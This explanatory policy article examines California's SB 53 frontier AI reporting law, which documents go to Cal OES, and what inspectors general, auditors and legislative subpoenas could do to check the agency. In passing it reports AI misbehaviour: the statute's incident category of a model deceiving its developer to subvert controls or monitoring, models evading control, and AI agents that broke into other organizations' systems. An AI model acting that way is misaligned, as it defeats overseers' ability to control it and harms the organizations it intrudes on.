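# Who oversees the state agencies that receive confidential frontier AI reports

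## What must AI companies report to California, and who may read it?

Frontier AI reporting laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to tell a government agency about serious dangers from those models. California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed related laws.

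Companies publish some of what SB 53 requires on their own websites. The rest goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), an agency better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes, and members of the public have no right to see it. Cal OES may catch a company that plays down a danger, but somebody else has to notice if Cal OES leaves the company's report unread. SB 53 deals almost entirely with checking the companies. Whether anyone can check the agency depends first on who may see the reports.

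### Whom the law covers

The act applies to frontier developers, which are people or companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that learned from a broad data set and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must send the state regular risk summaries.

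The whole scheme turns on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
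- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Legislature excluded risks from information already publicly available in much the same form, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

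Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and manage these risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The public can read these documents and hold a company to them, but has no access to the incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and employee reports that go to the state.

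### Incident reports

A frontier developer must tell Cal OES about any critical safety incident, unless it has chosen to follow a federal reporting standard that Cal OES has designated as equivalent. The act defines four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
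2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A model's deception of its developer is the only kind of incident that can trigger a report before anyone has come to harm. The theft of a model's weights does not qualify by itself. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, describes an earlier version of the bill with a lower bar. Any unauthorized access to the weights would have counted, as would any such deception outside a test, whether or not it showed increased risk.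 Under the final definitions, Cal OES could go a long time without receiving a mandatory incident report, and an outsider could not easily tell whether nothing had happened or companies had failed to report.

The developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This can be an agency other than Cal OES, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. Committee staff understood the two duties as cumulative, so a developer that had called the police would still have to report to Cal OES within the 15 days.

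Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", but the operative sections don't define a review, set a deadline for one or require anyone to act on the result, so an official could arguably comply by reading each report once and filing it.

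Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass an incident report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The act does not require Cal OES to send any individual report to anyone, however serious it is.

### Internal-use risk summaries

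Companies often run their most capable models internally before releasing them, so a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that internal use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 11 September, explains that this is required because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment and transparency reports cover only released models.

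By default, a developer reports to Cal OES every three months. It can set another reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing, and the act does not require Cal OES to approve the change. The developer also controls much of the content. It must submit a summary of "any assessment", so what Cal OES receives depends on which assessments the developer makes. The developer's published framework must describe how it assesses internal use, and the developer must comply with that framework, but the act sets no standard that an assessment must meet.

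Nobody has an express duty to read these summaries. The act requires Cal OES to build a channel for submitting them, limit access to them and protect them from intrusion, but it requires review only of incident reports. The Assembly Appropriations Committee made the same distinction in its cost estimate, under which Cal OES would "receive" the summaries and "review" the incident reports. The estimate appears in a September floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Cal OES may well read every quarterly summary, but if it neglected them, an outside body would struggle to name the duty the agency had breached.

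The provision for passing reports on also does not mention internal-use risk summaries. Section 22757.13, which governs how Cal OES handles what it receives, allows the transmission of "reports of critical safety incidents" and of reports from covered employees, meaning certain safety staff at the companies. The annual report that Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor from 2027 also leaves out the summaries, since it covers only critical safety incidents that the agency has reviewed.

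The omission can be read in two ways. Cal OES may arguably still share a summary, because no sentence in the act forbids it and because the access rule admits "personnel with a specific need to know" without requiring that they work for Cal OES. A lawyer in the Attorney General's office who was investigating a false summary would seem to have such a need. But the next subdivision, which exempts documents from public records requests, lists the internal-use assessments by name alongside the incident and employee reports, so the drafters evidently knew how to include them. A cautious agency would probably conclude that it has no authority to volunteer the summaries, even to the Legislature. That leaves open whether another body could use its own legal powers to demand them.

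### Employee reports

SB 53 also protects some employees who report on their own companies. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. The July version of the bill also covered contractors, but amendments in September removed them.

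SB 53's whistleblower protection applies to disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but not to Cal OES. An employee could still use the agency's public reporting form, but would have to rely for protection on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

The act requires an annual summary of the employee reports that the Attorney General's office has reviewed, but it does not expressly require the office to review them. Employees may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, and older law requires the office to refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation.

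| Document | Who sends it, and when | Who must read it | Who may pass it on, and to whom | What the public may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Frontier developer, to Cal OES, within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES | Cal OES or the Attorney General, to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies | Not the report itself; anonymized, combined information goes into an annual report from 2027 |
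| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developer, to Cal OES, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets | No express duty on anyone | No express power | Nothing; the annual report omits it |
| Employee report | Covered employee, to the Attorney General, by choice | No express duty in SB 53 | Cal OES or the Attorney General, to the same recipients as an incident report | Not the report itself; anonymized, combined information goes into the Attorney General's annual report from 2027 |

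### The secrecy rules

The California Public Records Act lets anyone ask a state agency for its records, but SB 53 exempts all three kinds of report. When the Legislature narrows public access, the state constitution requires it to identify the interest it is protecting and show why that interest needs protection. The Legislature did so in one sentence, which says that releasing some of the information in the reports could endanger people or "compromise the response to an incident".

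This is a reasonable ground for withholding a report from the public if, say, it describes how a model helped someone make a pathogen, but it gives no reason to withhold reports from a legislator or an auditor who could read them in confidence. The exemption also covers only the reports themselves. A log showing when Cal OES staff opened each file would fall outside its wording, although another exemption in the Public Records Act might apply.

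For reports on internal use, Cal OES must also take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to personnel with a specific need to know the information. This rule covers "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", which could include more than the periodic summaries. An incident report must disclose whether the incident involved internal use, and if it did, the report may also fall under the need-to-know rule. Cal OES would then have to restrict access to a report that it is also expressly allowed to send to the Legislature.

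The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote jointly that Cal OES would have to take serious steps to keep the summaries from cybercriminals and foreign adversaries, and that without "ironclad safeguards" the reporting could make people less safe. They also thought a three-month reporting cycle was unnecessary. Their security concern is fair, since a collection of risk assessments from every leading AI company would be an attractive target. But restricting access to a few people also makes oversight harder, because fewer people could notice if the summaries went unread.

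### The agency that receives the reports

Cal OES is part of the governor's office. It coordinates the state's response to major emergencies, helps local governments prepare for and recover from disasters, and acts as California's agent in securing federal disaster aid. It also runs the 9-1-1 system and a large grants program. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), for a hearing on 5 March, puts the governor's proposed 2026–27 budget for the agency at $3 billion and 1,914 positions. Grants and disaster funding account for $2.4 billion of the budget.

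Cal OES is part of the governor's office, so an incident report passed to the governor stays within the same chain of command. Most other state agencies also answer to the governor. Of the recipients the act names, only the Legislature and the federal government are clearly outside that chain.

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which Cal OES oversees, is responsible for the reporting portal. On its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES invites developers and members of the public to submit incident reports and internal-use summaries confidentially. The center's ordinary work is cybersecurity. In a budget request for 2023–24, Cal OES, the California Military Department, the Department of Technology and the Highway Patrol described the center as leading state efforts to identify and reduce cyber threats. Its staff probably know how to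 handle sensitive technical reports, but it takes different expertise to judge whether a company has properly assessed the risk that its model could help build a biological weapon or evade human control.

The governor's proposed budget included two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53. The money was for a fiscal year that began in July 2026, six months after the reporting duties did. The committee's staff wrote that it would pay for establishing the two reporting mechanisms and did not mention analyzing the reports, but their description was only one sentence long, so it is weak evidence of how the two employees will spend their time. The staff recommended holding the proposal open, and the enacted budget may differ.

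They are low compared with the estimate of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which thought that Cal OES's continuing costs might reach the low millions of dollars a year, depending on staffing, and that the one-time costs of setting up the incident reporting system might be significant. Budget staff relayed the administration's explanation that late amendments had kept the agency's costs out of the bill's fiscal analysis. These accounts can both be true, because the Assembly produced more than one floor analysis. The earlier one, also titled *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), includes no cost for Cal OES. It allots eight staff and about $2 million a year to the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, for work that included setting up the reporting mechanisms and reviewing incident reports.

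By then the bill had already moved that work to Cal OES, which now receives the reports. The governor's budget still proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for the Department of Justice, four times as many positions as for Cal OES. The department has its own duties under the act, including enforcement and handling employee reports, so the figure is not necessarily a mistake. Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* put the department's request at $4.3 million in one-time and ongoing funding, which matches the proposal's total for its first two years.

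### Why Cal OES?

California has considered giving this work to other bodies. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, proposed a specialized Board of Frontier Models in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 that the state set up a system for reporting adverse events. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to report incidents to the Attorney General and to publish their internal-use risk assessments, with redactions, on their own websites.

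The amendments of 5 September redirected incident reports to Cal OES and replaced the internal-use assessments with confidential summaries for the same agency. The committee took up the amended bill on 11 September, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the Senate's final vote, 29 to 8, on 13 September. The earlier floor analysis shows signs of haste. It covers the amended bill, but the bill author's statement in it still has companies reporting incidents to the Attorney General.

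Committee staff gave a general reason for the change from publication to confidentiality, listing it among amendments that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The act, the committee's analyses and the Assembly floor analyses give no reason for choosing Cal OES. Committee staff came closest to discussing the agency's suitability in a remark about its limits. They wrote that urgent incidents should go to law enforcement first because those authorities would be able to respond swiftly and effectively "in ways OES may not be".

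Lawmakers may have chosen Cal OES because it already had a cybersecurity center that handled confidential threat information, or because companies may write more candidly to an agency that cannot sue them, but those documents support neither explanation. The amendments separated the office that receives incident reports from the office that enforces the law. Under the July version, the Attorney General would have seen a late or evasive incident report as soon as it arrived. Under the final act, the Attorney General alone can seek civil penalties but has to learn of the problem from Cal OES or another source.

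## Which outside checks do agencies that hold secrets usually have, and which does Cal OES lack?

People can check on most government agencies by requesting their records or reading what journalists find in them. This doesn't work when the files are secret, so the federal government lets a few outsiders see them. For intelligence agencies, these outsiders are mainly inspectors general, two congressional committees and a special court. Cal OES appears to have no close equivalent of any of them for its AI files, although it needs a court much less than it needs an inspector general or a legislative committee.

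### The federal model

An inspector general audits and investigates a government agency from inside the executive branch. Congress created the modern system in the *Inspector General Act of 1978*, which calls the offices "independent and objective units" and charges them with keeping both the agency's head and Congress informed. The Departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security have inspectors general under this act, and the Central Intelligence Agency has one under a separate law.

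The most important power of inspectors general is access to records. Under section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, they may see all records available to their agency that relate to its programs. The agency can't cite a general confidentiality rule to refuse, because only a law that expressly mentions the inspector general can limit this right. The main exception is grand jury material, which the Attorney General can withhold on certain grounds. Inspectors general can also subpoena documents from companies, but not from federal agencies. If their own agency unreasonably refuses a request, they must report the refusal to the agency's head and can also tell Congress.

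An inspector general cannot order an agency to make changes. The agency's head has six months from an audit report to decide how to respond to each recommendation, and a year from the report to finish acting on that decision. If the agency misses the second deadline, the inspector general lists the unfinished action in every semiannual report to Congress until it is complete. The inspector general cannot publish information that the law keeps secret, so Congress may learn more than the public does.

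Several rules protect the independence of inspectors general. They hire their own staff, and the president's budget must show Congress how much money they originally requested. The Inspector General Act, as published by the council of federal inspectors general (CIGIE, 2017), puts them under the "general supervision" of the agency's head, who usually cannot stop an audit. The Secretary of Defense can stop one to protect certain national security information, but Congress must then be told.

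The second check is the House and Senate intelligence committees. The National Security Act requires intelligence agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures and illegal activity. The committees can hold closed hearings, read classified documents and issue subpoenas, and the president cannot dismiss their members. But they depend on the agencies to be candid, and the president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders.

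The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, decides whether the government may conduct certain kinds of surveillance. The Chief Justice chooses its eleven members from federal district judges, who have life tenure. A judge can demand more information before approving an application, and the court's rules require the government to report any failure to comply with an order. The Attorney General must give the court's significant opinions to committees of Congress.

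The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually hears only from the government, so it can miss errors that an auditor would find. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The court had approved all four. After the report, the court ordered the government to explain how the FBI would make future applications accurate.

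A surveillance court would have little to decide, because Cal OES does not need a court's permission to receive or read a company's report, and reading one does not intrude on anyone's home or phone calls. The other two checks are more relevant. An inspector general with the powers that federal inspectors general have could look at the internal-use risk summaries, find out whether anyone had read them, and tell legislators without publishing the contents.

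### California's inspectors general

California does not appear to have a general inspector general law. Instead, the Legislature has created inspector general offices for particular departments and projects, including the three below.

| Office | What it examines | Who chooses its head | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Inspector General | The state prison system | The governor, with Senate confirmation | Six years |
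| High-Speed Rail Authority Office of the Inspector General | The high-speed rail project and its contractors | The governor, from three candidates nominated by a legislative committee | Four years |
| Independent Office of Audits and Investigations | The state transportation department (Caltrans) and bodies that receive transportation funds from it | The governor, with Senate confirmation | Six years |

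None of the three has general authority over Cal OES. Section 6126 of the California Penal Code directs the prisons inspector general to examine the Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation. The Caltrans office comes slightly closer, because section 14461 of the California Government Code lets it inspect the records of outside bodies that receive transportation money from Caltrans. If Cal OES received such money, the office could examine how Cal OES spent it, but it would have no reason to open an AI company's incident report. SB 53 did not create an inspector general either. The state may have other specialized offices, but any of them would need its own legal authority over Cal OES, and no law appears to grant it.

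The inspector general of the U.S. Department of Homeland Security can examine part of Cal OES's work, because Cal OES handles large amounts of federal disaster aid and the inspector general audits how states use it. That authority is tied to federal programs, so it would not normally extend to reports that companies send to the state under a California law.

California could have given Cal OES the kind of outside check it has already created elsewhere, such as the inspector general for prisons. The inspector general's office is not part of any other government body, and under section 6125 of the California Penal Code the inspector general can be removed only for good cause. The governor, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly can each require an audit, and the inspector general can also start one without a request. Section 6132 requires a yearly summary for the governor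 and the Legislature, with a public version that covers whether the prison department has carried out earlier recommendations.

The rail inspector general has similar protection against removal, and the Legislature has more influence over who gets the job. Under section 187020 of the California Public Utilities Code, the governor must choose from three people nominated by the Joint Legislative Audit Committee, which has members from both houses and also approves requests for state audits. The Joint Legislative Audit Committee (2023) sent Newsom its first list in June 2023, about a year after the Legislature created the office. All three candidates had worked as government auditors. Under section 187022 of the same code, the office sends its proposed budget directly to the state Department of Finance, so the rail authority doesn't control the request.

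The Caltrans office is less separate from the department it examines. The Legislature's digest of *Assembly Bill No. 380* (2019) describes it as part of Caltrans, although the governor appoints its head for a fixed term. This is closer to the federal arrangement, in which an inspector general belongs to the agency but is legally protected from its management.

Auditors of secret files also need a way to report what they find. An undated draft bill published by the California State Assembly would let the rail inspector general withhold any part of a report that revealed a dangerous weakness, such as one in information security. The office would have to publish the rest and disclose and explain the omission. It would give the confidential part to officials who oversee the rail project, possibly including the chairs of two legislative committees, and reconsider every 120 days whether to keep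 it secret. Whether or not the bill became law, this procedure would work well for an audit of Cal OES's AI files, because legislators could learn about a failure without the public learning how to exploit it.

Cal OES has an outside auditor, the State Auditor. The Auditor's powers come from a different set of laws, and the Auditor works for the state as a whole rather than watching one agency continuously.

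### Internal reviews and the Department of Finance

The State Leadership Accountability Act also requires California agencies to review their own internal controls every two years. Internal controls are the procedures an agency uses to prevent mistakes, waste and abuse, such as having one employee confirm that another has processed a document. The Independent Office of Audits and Investigations (2026) submitted such a review to the state's transportation secretary for the two years ending on 31 December 2025.

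SB 53 took effect the next day. If Cal OES follows the same reporting cycle, its most recent review covers only the time before companies had to file AI reports, and the first review to include those filings will cover the period ending in December 2027. Even then, the agency will mostly be assessing itself. These reviews deal with an organization's main risks, so a review of such a large agency could easily leave out a few employees who handle AI reports.

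The Office of State Audits and Evaluations, part of the Department of Finance, audits other state departments. It could check whether Cal OES has a procedure for reading the summaries and whether staff follow it. But SB 53 does not require such an audit, and the directors of finance and Cal OES both work for the governor. An internal auditor at Cal OES would also lack independence, because they would report to the agency's management. Either auditor could catch carelessness but would be poorly placed to expose a decision by the governor's office to ignore a report.

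### Can legislators receive confidential briefings?

SB 53 does not name a legislative committee to receive incident reports or require regular briefings, and no committee appears to have a standing arrangement to hear about these reports in confidence. Federal intelligence agencies, by contrast, must keep their congressional committees informed. Without a similar rule, California legislators might not know that there is anything to ask about.

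The California Constitution requires legislative committees to meet in public except for a short list of purposes, including personnel matters, certain litigation and the security of legislators, their staff and their buildings. A briefing about an AI company's risk assessment does not obviously fit any of these purposes, so California probably couldn't hold closed hearings like those of the congressional intelligence committees without amending its constitution. Officials could still brief a committee's chair or a few members privately. That would be better than nothing, but the full committee could not question the agency together about the details.

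### What "cleared" means in a state

California cannot solve this problem by granting security clearances to the legislators and auditors who would read the reports. A security clearance is an official federal decision that someone is eligible to see classified information, and states do not grant these clearances. Executive Order 13526, which governs most classification, applies to information that the federal government owns, produces or controls.

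An AI company's assessment of its own model usually meets none of these conditions. Most state AI filings (the incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and similar documents that developers send to state agencies) are confidential because of state law. Some may be more dangerous than many classified documents, but that does not make them classified. California can decide who reads them, and a state auditor does not need federal permission. Here, "cleared" could only mean authorized by the state, perhaps after a background check and a signed confidentiality agreement. SB 53's need-to-know rule does not mention a federal clearance.

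A filing could contain classified material if, for example, a developer had an incident while doing secret work for the military, or learned from an intelligence agency that a foreign government had stolen its model. The Atomic Energy Act also restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, and the federal government holds that this applies even to information that private people produce. A risk assessment that reproduced a model's detailed answers about building a nuclear bomb could therefore contain restricted information even if no federal agency had helped write it.

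Federal rules would then determine who could read the classified parts. A reader would need a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, and Cal OES would have to store the document in an approved facility. The Department of Homeland Security can sponsor clearances for state officials, usually at the Secret level, and a governor may receive access without a background investigation. State legislators have no similar automatic access, so those who oversee the governor might be unable to read a document that the governor can.

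A company with classified work would have to leave the classified details out of its filing and report them to the appropriate federal agency. If it sent them to Cal OES by mistake, Cal OES would need to isolate the document and contact federal authorities. The risk of such a mistake would be a weak reason to keep auditors away from the whole collection, because they could still examine the other filings and the records of who had opened them.

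### Is the comparison fair?

One could object that inspectors general and intelligence committees exist for agencies with thousands of employees and the power to spy on people, while Cal OES receives a modest number of documents from a few companies. If ten large developers filed every quarter, it would receive 40 internal-use risk summaries a year. An inspector general's office could be larger than the two-person team proposed to handle the reports. California's practice supports this objection, since the three inspectors general above oversee a prison system and very expensive transportation programs.

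This is a good argument against creating a new office for the AI files alone, but a weaker one against giving anyone the power to inspect them. Because the collection is small, one auditor could probably find out in a few days whether Cal OES had opened all 40 summaries. The potential harm doesn't depend on the number of documents, since a single unread report could describe a model that helps people make biological weapons. The public also has few ways to learn about an ignored AI report, whereas it can learn about a delayed railway from newspapers and public records.

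A more difficult objection is that federal inspectors general may be too weak a model to copy. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 of them, including all but two of those at cabinet departments, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. They received two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". Law & Crime reported that Congress had responded to dismissals in Trump's first term by passing a 2022 requirement for 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons, but he provided neither in 2025. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked for both, and CBS News reported that they had received no response by the time a court ruled eight months later.

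Eight of the dismissed officials sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of *Storch v. Hegseth*, Judge Ana Reyes concluded on 24 September 2025 that Trump had almost certainly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the officials. She reasoned that he could give Congress the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. She also postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Government Executive, 2025).

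On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in that case that Congress could not protect the commissioner from dismissal without cause, as the National Law Review's *At-Will Agencies, Vulnerable Insiders* explains. The inspectors general have a somewhat different claim, because their statute requires notice and reasons for a dismissal rather than cause. In July, Reyes told both sides in the inspectors general's case to prepare for motions that could decide it without a trial. As of 22 July 2026, 18 months after the dismissals, the inspectors general had won no relief.

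It is also unclear how far *Slaughter* extends. A district judge later held that Congress can still restrict the dismissal of inferior officers, who are supervised by more senior ones. In *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026) agree with the judge but think the question may soon reach the Supreme Court. The ruling might protect inspectors general, because they have supervisors. But the 1886 precedent behind it involved an officer whose appointment Congress had given to a department head, while the president appoints the inspectors general of cabinet departments.

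Inspectors general can be weakened without being dismissed. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) also describes canceled reports and deleted web pages at their offices. In October 2026, *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him* (Talking Points Memo) reported that the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency was trying to cut his inspector general's budget by more than 60 percent. The office had been involved in an earlier investigation of him, and its staff told Congress they expected to lose 70 to 80 percent of their positions. Talking Points Memo is a partisan outlet and presents the cut as retaliation, but a cut this large would end most of the office's investigations whatever the reason for it.

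These events show that an inspector general's power to read every document provides little oversight if the president can remove the inspector general. But California does not have to copy the federal rules on dismissal, because *Slaughter* interprets the part of the US Constitution that gives federal executive power to the president and does not control how a state limits its governor. California already requires good cause to remove its inspectors general for prisons and rail. Reyes's reason for refusing reinstatement would also be weaker under such a rule, because a governor who lacked good cause could not make the dismissal lawful by waiting 30 days.

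California's protections also have gaps. The governor still appoints these officials, a court could take months to decide whether there was good cause for a removal, and the Legislature and governor could cut an office's funding without removing anyone. An inspector general for Cal OES would therefore be more useful if legislators could also obtain the records.

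## What can the Legislature and its analyst find out?

The California Legislature wrote SB 53 and can amend it. It also approves Cal OES's budget, and its committees can question officials and demand documents. A legislator needs no special authority to ask how many AI reports Cal OES has received or whether anyone has read them. Obtaining the reports themselves is harder, and a committee that obtained one would have trouble discussing it.

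### The October 2026 hearings

Committees usually begin by inviting an agency to a public hearing. Agencies have good reason to accept, because the same legislators vote on their budgets.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection held an oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October 2026. Members questioned executives and experts about companies losing control of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026), published by Abridged, a news site run by the Sacramento public broadcaster PBS KVIE. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills when the Legislature returned.

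It is unclear whether anyone from Cal OES testified or, if so, what they disclosed. Members could have asked how many reports the agency had received, how quickly staff had opened them and how many it had passed on, since SB 53 does not make those numbers secret. But an official who described the contents of an incident report to members would also have been describing them to the public. And members would have needed the agency's records to check any claim that staff had read every report.

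The hearing was part of Outcomes Review, a program in which Assembly members examine how laws work after they pass. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas' *Speaker Rivas Expands First-in-Nation Outcomes Review Oversight Program, Releases Inaugural Annual Report* (2026) describes the hearing as the first for the laws chosen for 2027. The program began in 2026 with 15 members and ten committees, and the Assembly has now made it permanent, with support from its Office of Policy and Research. This gives Bauer-Kahan's committee a reason to return to SB 53 and staff to help.

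Outcomes Review relies on public hearings, community meetings, and advice from experts and people affected by a law. These are good ways to find out whether a housing law has led to new housing. They are less useful for SB 53, because people at a community meeting are unlikely to know whether state employees have read the confidential risk summaries.

The Senate also held a hearing on AI in October. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes testimony from Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Saurous said auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them. This problem with checking the companies would remain even if Cal OES read every report promptly.

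Senator Josh Becker hosted a two-day forum with AI experts in the last week of October, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). The forum covered safety research and accountability, but it is unclear whether it was the hearing at which Saurous spoke. Cal OES's role in the Senate's inquiries is also unclear, as is its role in the Assembly's.

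Legislators had an obvious reason to focus on the companies, whose agents had recently broken into other organizations' computer systems. An expert panel convened by Newsom also focused on the companies in November. The panel recommendations that Jefferson Public Radio lists include independent auditors for AI models and a 48-hour deadline for incident reports, but none would give legislators access to the reports or have anyone check how Cal OES handles them.

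### Using the budget

The budget gives legislators a regular chance to question Cal OES. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), carried no appropriation, so the agency needs money from the state budget to carry it out. Legislators can reject the agency's request, change the amount or attach conditions. For example, they could withhold half the money until Cal OES reports how many summaries it has received and opened.

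They can also ask for such figures in the supplemental report that accompanies the budget. The Legislature uses this report to state what it wants from agencies, which usually cooperate, but the report does not have the force of law. A binding condition has to go into a budget bill, where the governor could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

Withholding all the money would make little sense as a punishment for neglecting the reports, because Cal OES would still receive them but have fewer people to read them. Legislators would also be unlikely to threaten the whole budget of an agency with so many other responsibilities over a two-person program.

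The Senate confirms the governor's appointee for director of Cal OES, which gives it another chance to seek information about the AI reports. If Governor-elect Xavier Becerra chooses a new director after he takes office in January 2027, senators could ask the nominee before they vote to promise regular figures on the reports. They couldn't enforce the promise, but they would have it on record.

### What if Cal OES refuses to share a report?

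Under SB 53, Cal OES "may" send incident reports to the Legislature, so it can refuse a committee's request for one without violating the act. It does not have to respond by a deadline or give a reason, and the act provides no appeal.

The committee's next step would be a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents. Section 9401 of the California Government Code lets the president of the Senate, the speaker of the Assembly or a committee's chair issue one, although a committee usually needs approval from its house's rules committee first. The full house can hold a witness in contempt for refusing to appear, answer a proper question or hand over documents. The refusal is also a misdemeanor under section 9412.

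This power doesn't depend on SB 53. The California Supreme Court held long ago that the Legislature can compel evidence to help it make laws, and in *Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association v. Padilla* (2016) the court again described the power to investigate as broad. A committee considering amendments to SB 53 could easily explain why it needed to know how the act was working. The word "may" in SB 53 means that Cal OES doesn't have to volunteer a report, but it doesn't clearly allow the agency to disobey a subpoena for one.

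Cal OES could still claim a privilege. Section 1040 of the California Evidence Code lets a public agency withhold information it received in confidence if a law forbids disclosure, or if the need for secrecy outweighs the need for disclosure in the interest of justice. The privilege applies to legislative inquiries as well as trials. For an incident report, Cal OES would have to argue that the need for secrecy outweighed the need for disclosure in that particular case, because SB 53 expressly permits disclosure to the Legislature.

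Cal OES would have a better argument for withholding internal-use risk summaries, because of the need-to-know rule and because the summaries are not on the list of documents it may send. A committee could reply that the rule protects the summaries from unauthorized access, and that a lawful subpoena authorizes access. It could also point to section 5 of the act, which preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law". The committee's reading seems somewhat better, since the Legislature would normally say so if it meant to give up its own power to investigate. But the question is untested, and a judge could reasonably disagree.

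A subpoena for Cal OES's own records would be easier to defend. The committee could demand a log of when each filing arrived, when staff first opened it and whether they referred it to anyone. It could ask Cal OES to replace the companies' names with numbers. The log would reveal little about any model. It would show whether the agency was reading its reports, but not whether staff had understood them.

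The committee could also ask a company for its incident report, because SB 53 does not forbid companies to share their own reports. The company might object that the report contains trade secrets. Even if it cooperated, the committee would learn what the company sent but not what Cal OES did with it.

Subpoenas can take a long time to enforce. In 2001, a California Senate committee voted to hold the energy company Enron in contempt for withholding documents about electricity trading, and Enron went to court to challenge the subpoenas. The New York City Council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, for a hearing on 5 October 2026. The company did not attend, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026), although Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent senior representatives who testified under oath. The council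 operates under different law, but a California committee would face the same problem if a witness defied its subpoena.

The Legislature would also face a political problem, because Democrats control both houses and the governor's office, and few legislators want to threaten an official from their own party's administration with contempt. They would probably need some evidence of neglect first, which is hard to get when the files are secret.

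### Could a committee keep a report secret?

A committee could probably receive an incident report without having to publish it. SB 53 exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, but that act doesn't cover the Legislature's own records. Those fall under the Legislative Open Records Act, which allows legislators to withhold records that other state laws exempt from disclosure. The committee would therefore have a good legal basis for refusing a journalist's request for its copy.

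Members would have difficulty discussing it because Article IV, section 7 of the California Constitution requires committees to hold their proceedings in public, apart from the few exceptions described earlier. Anyone attending may record them, and the Legislature must post its own video online within 24 hours and keep it available for at least 20 years.

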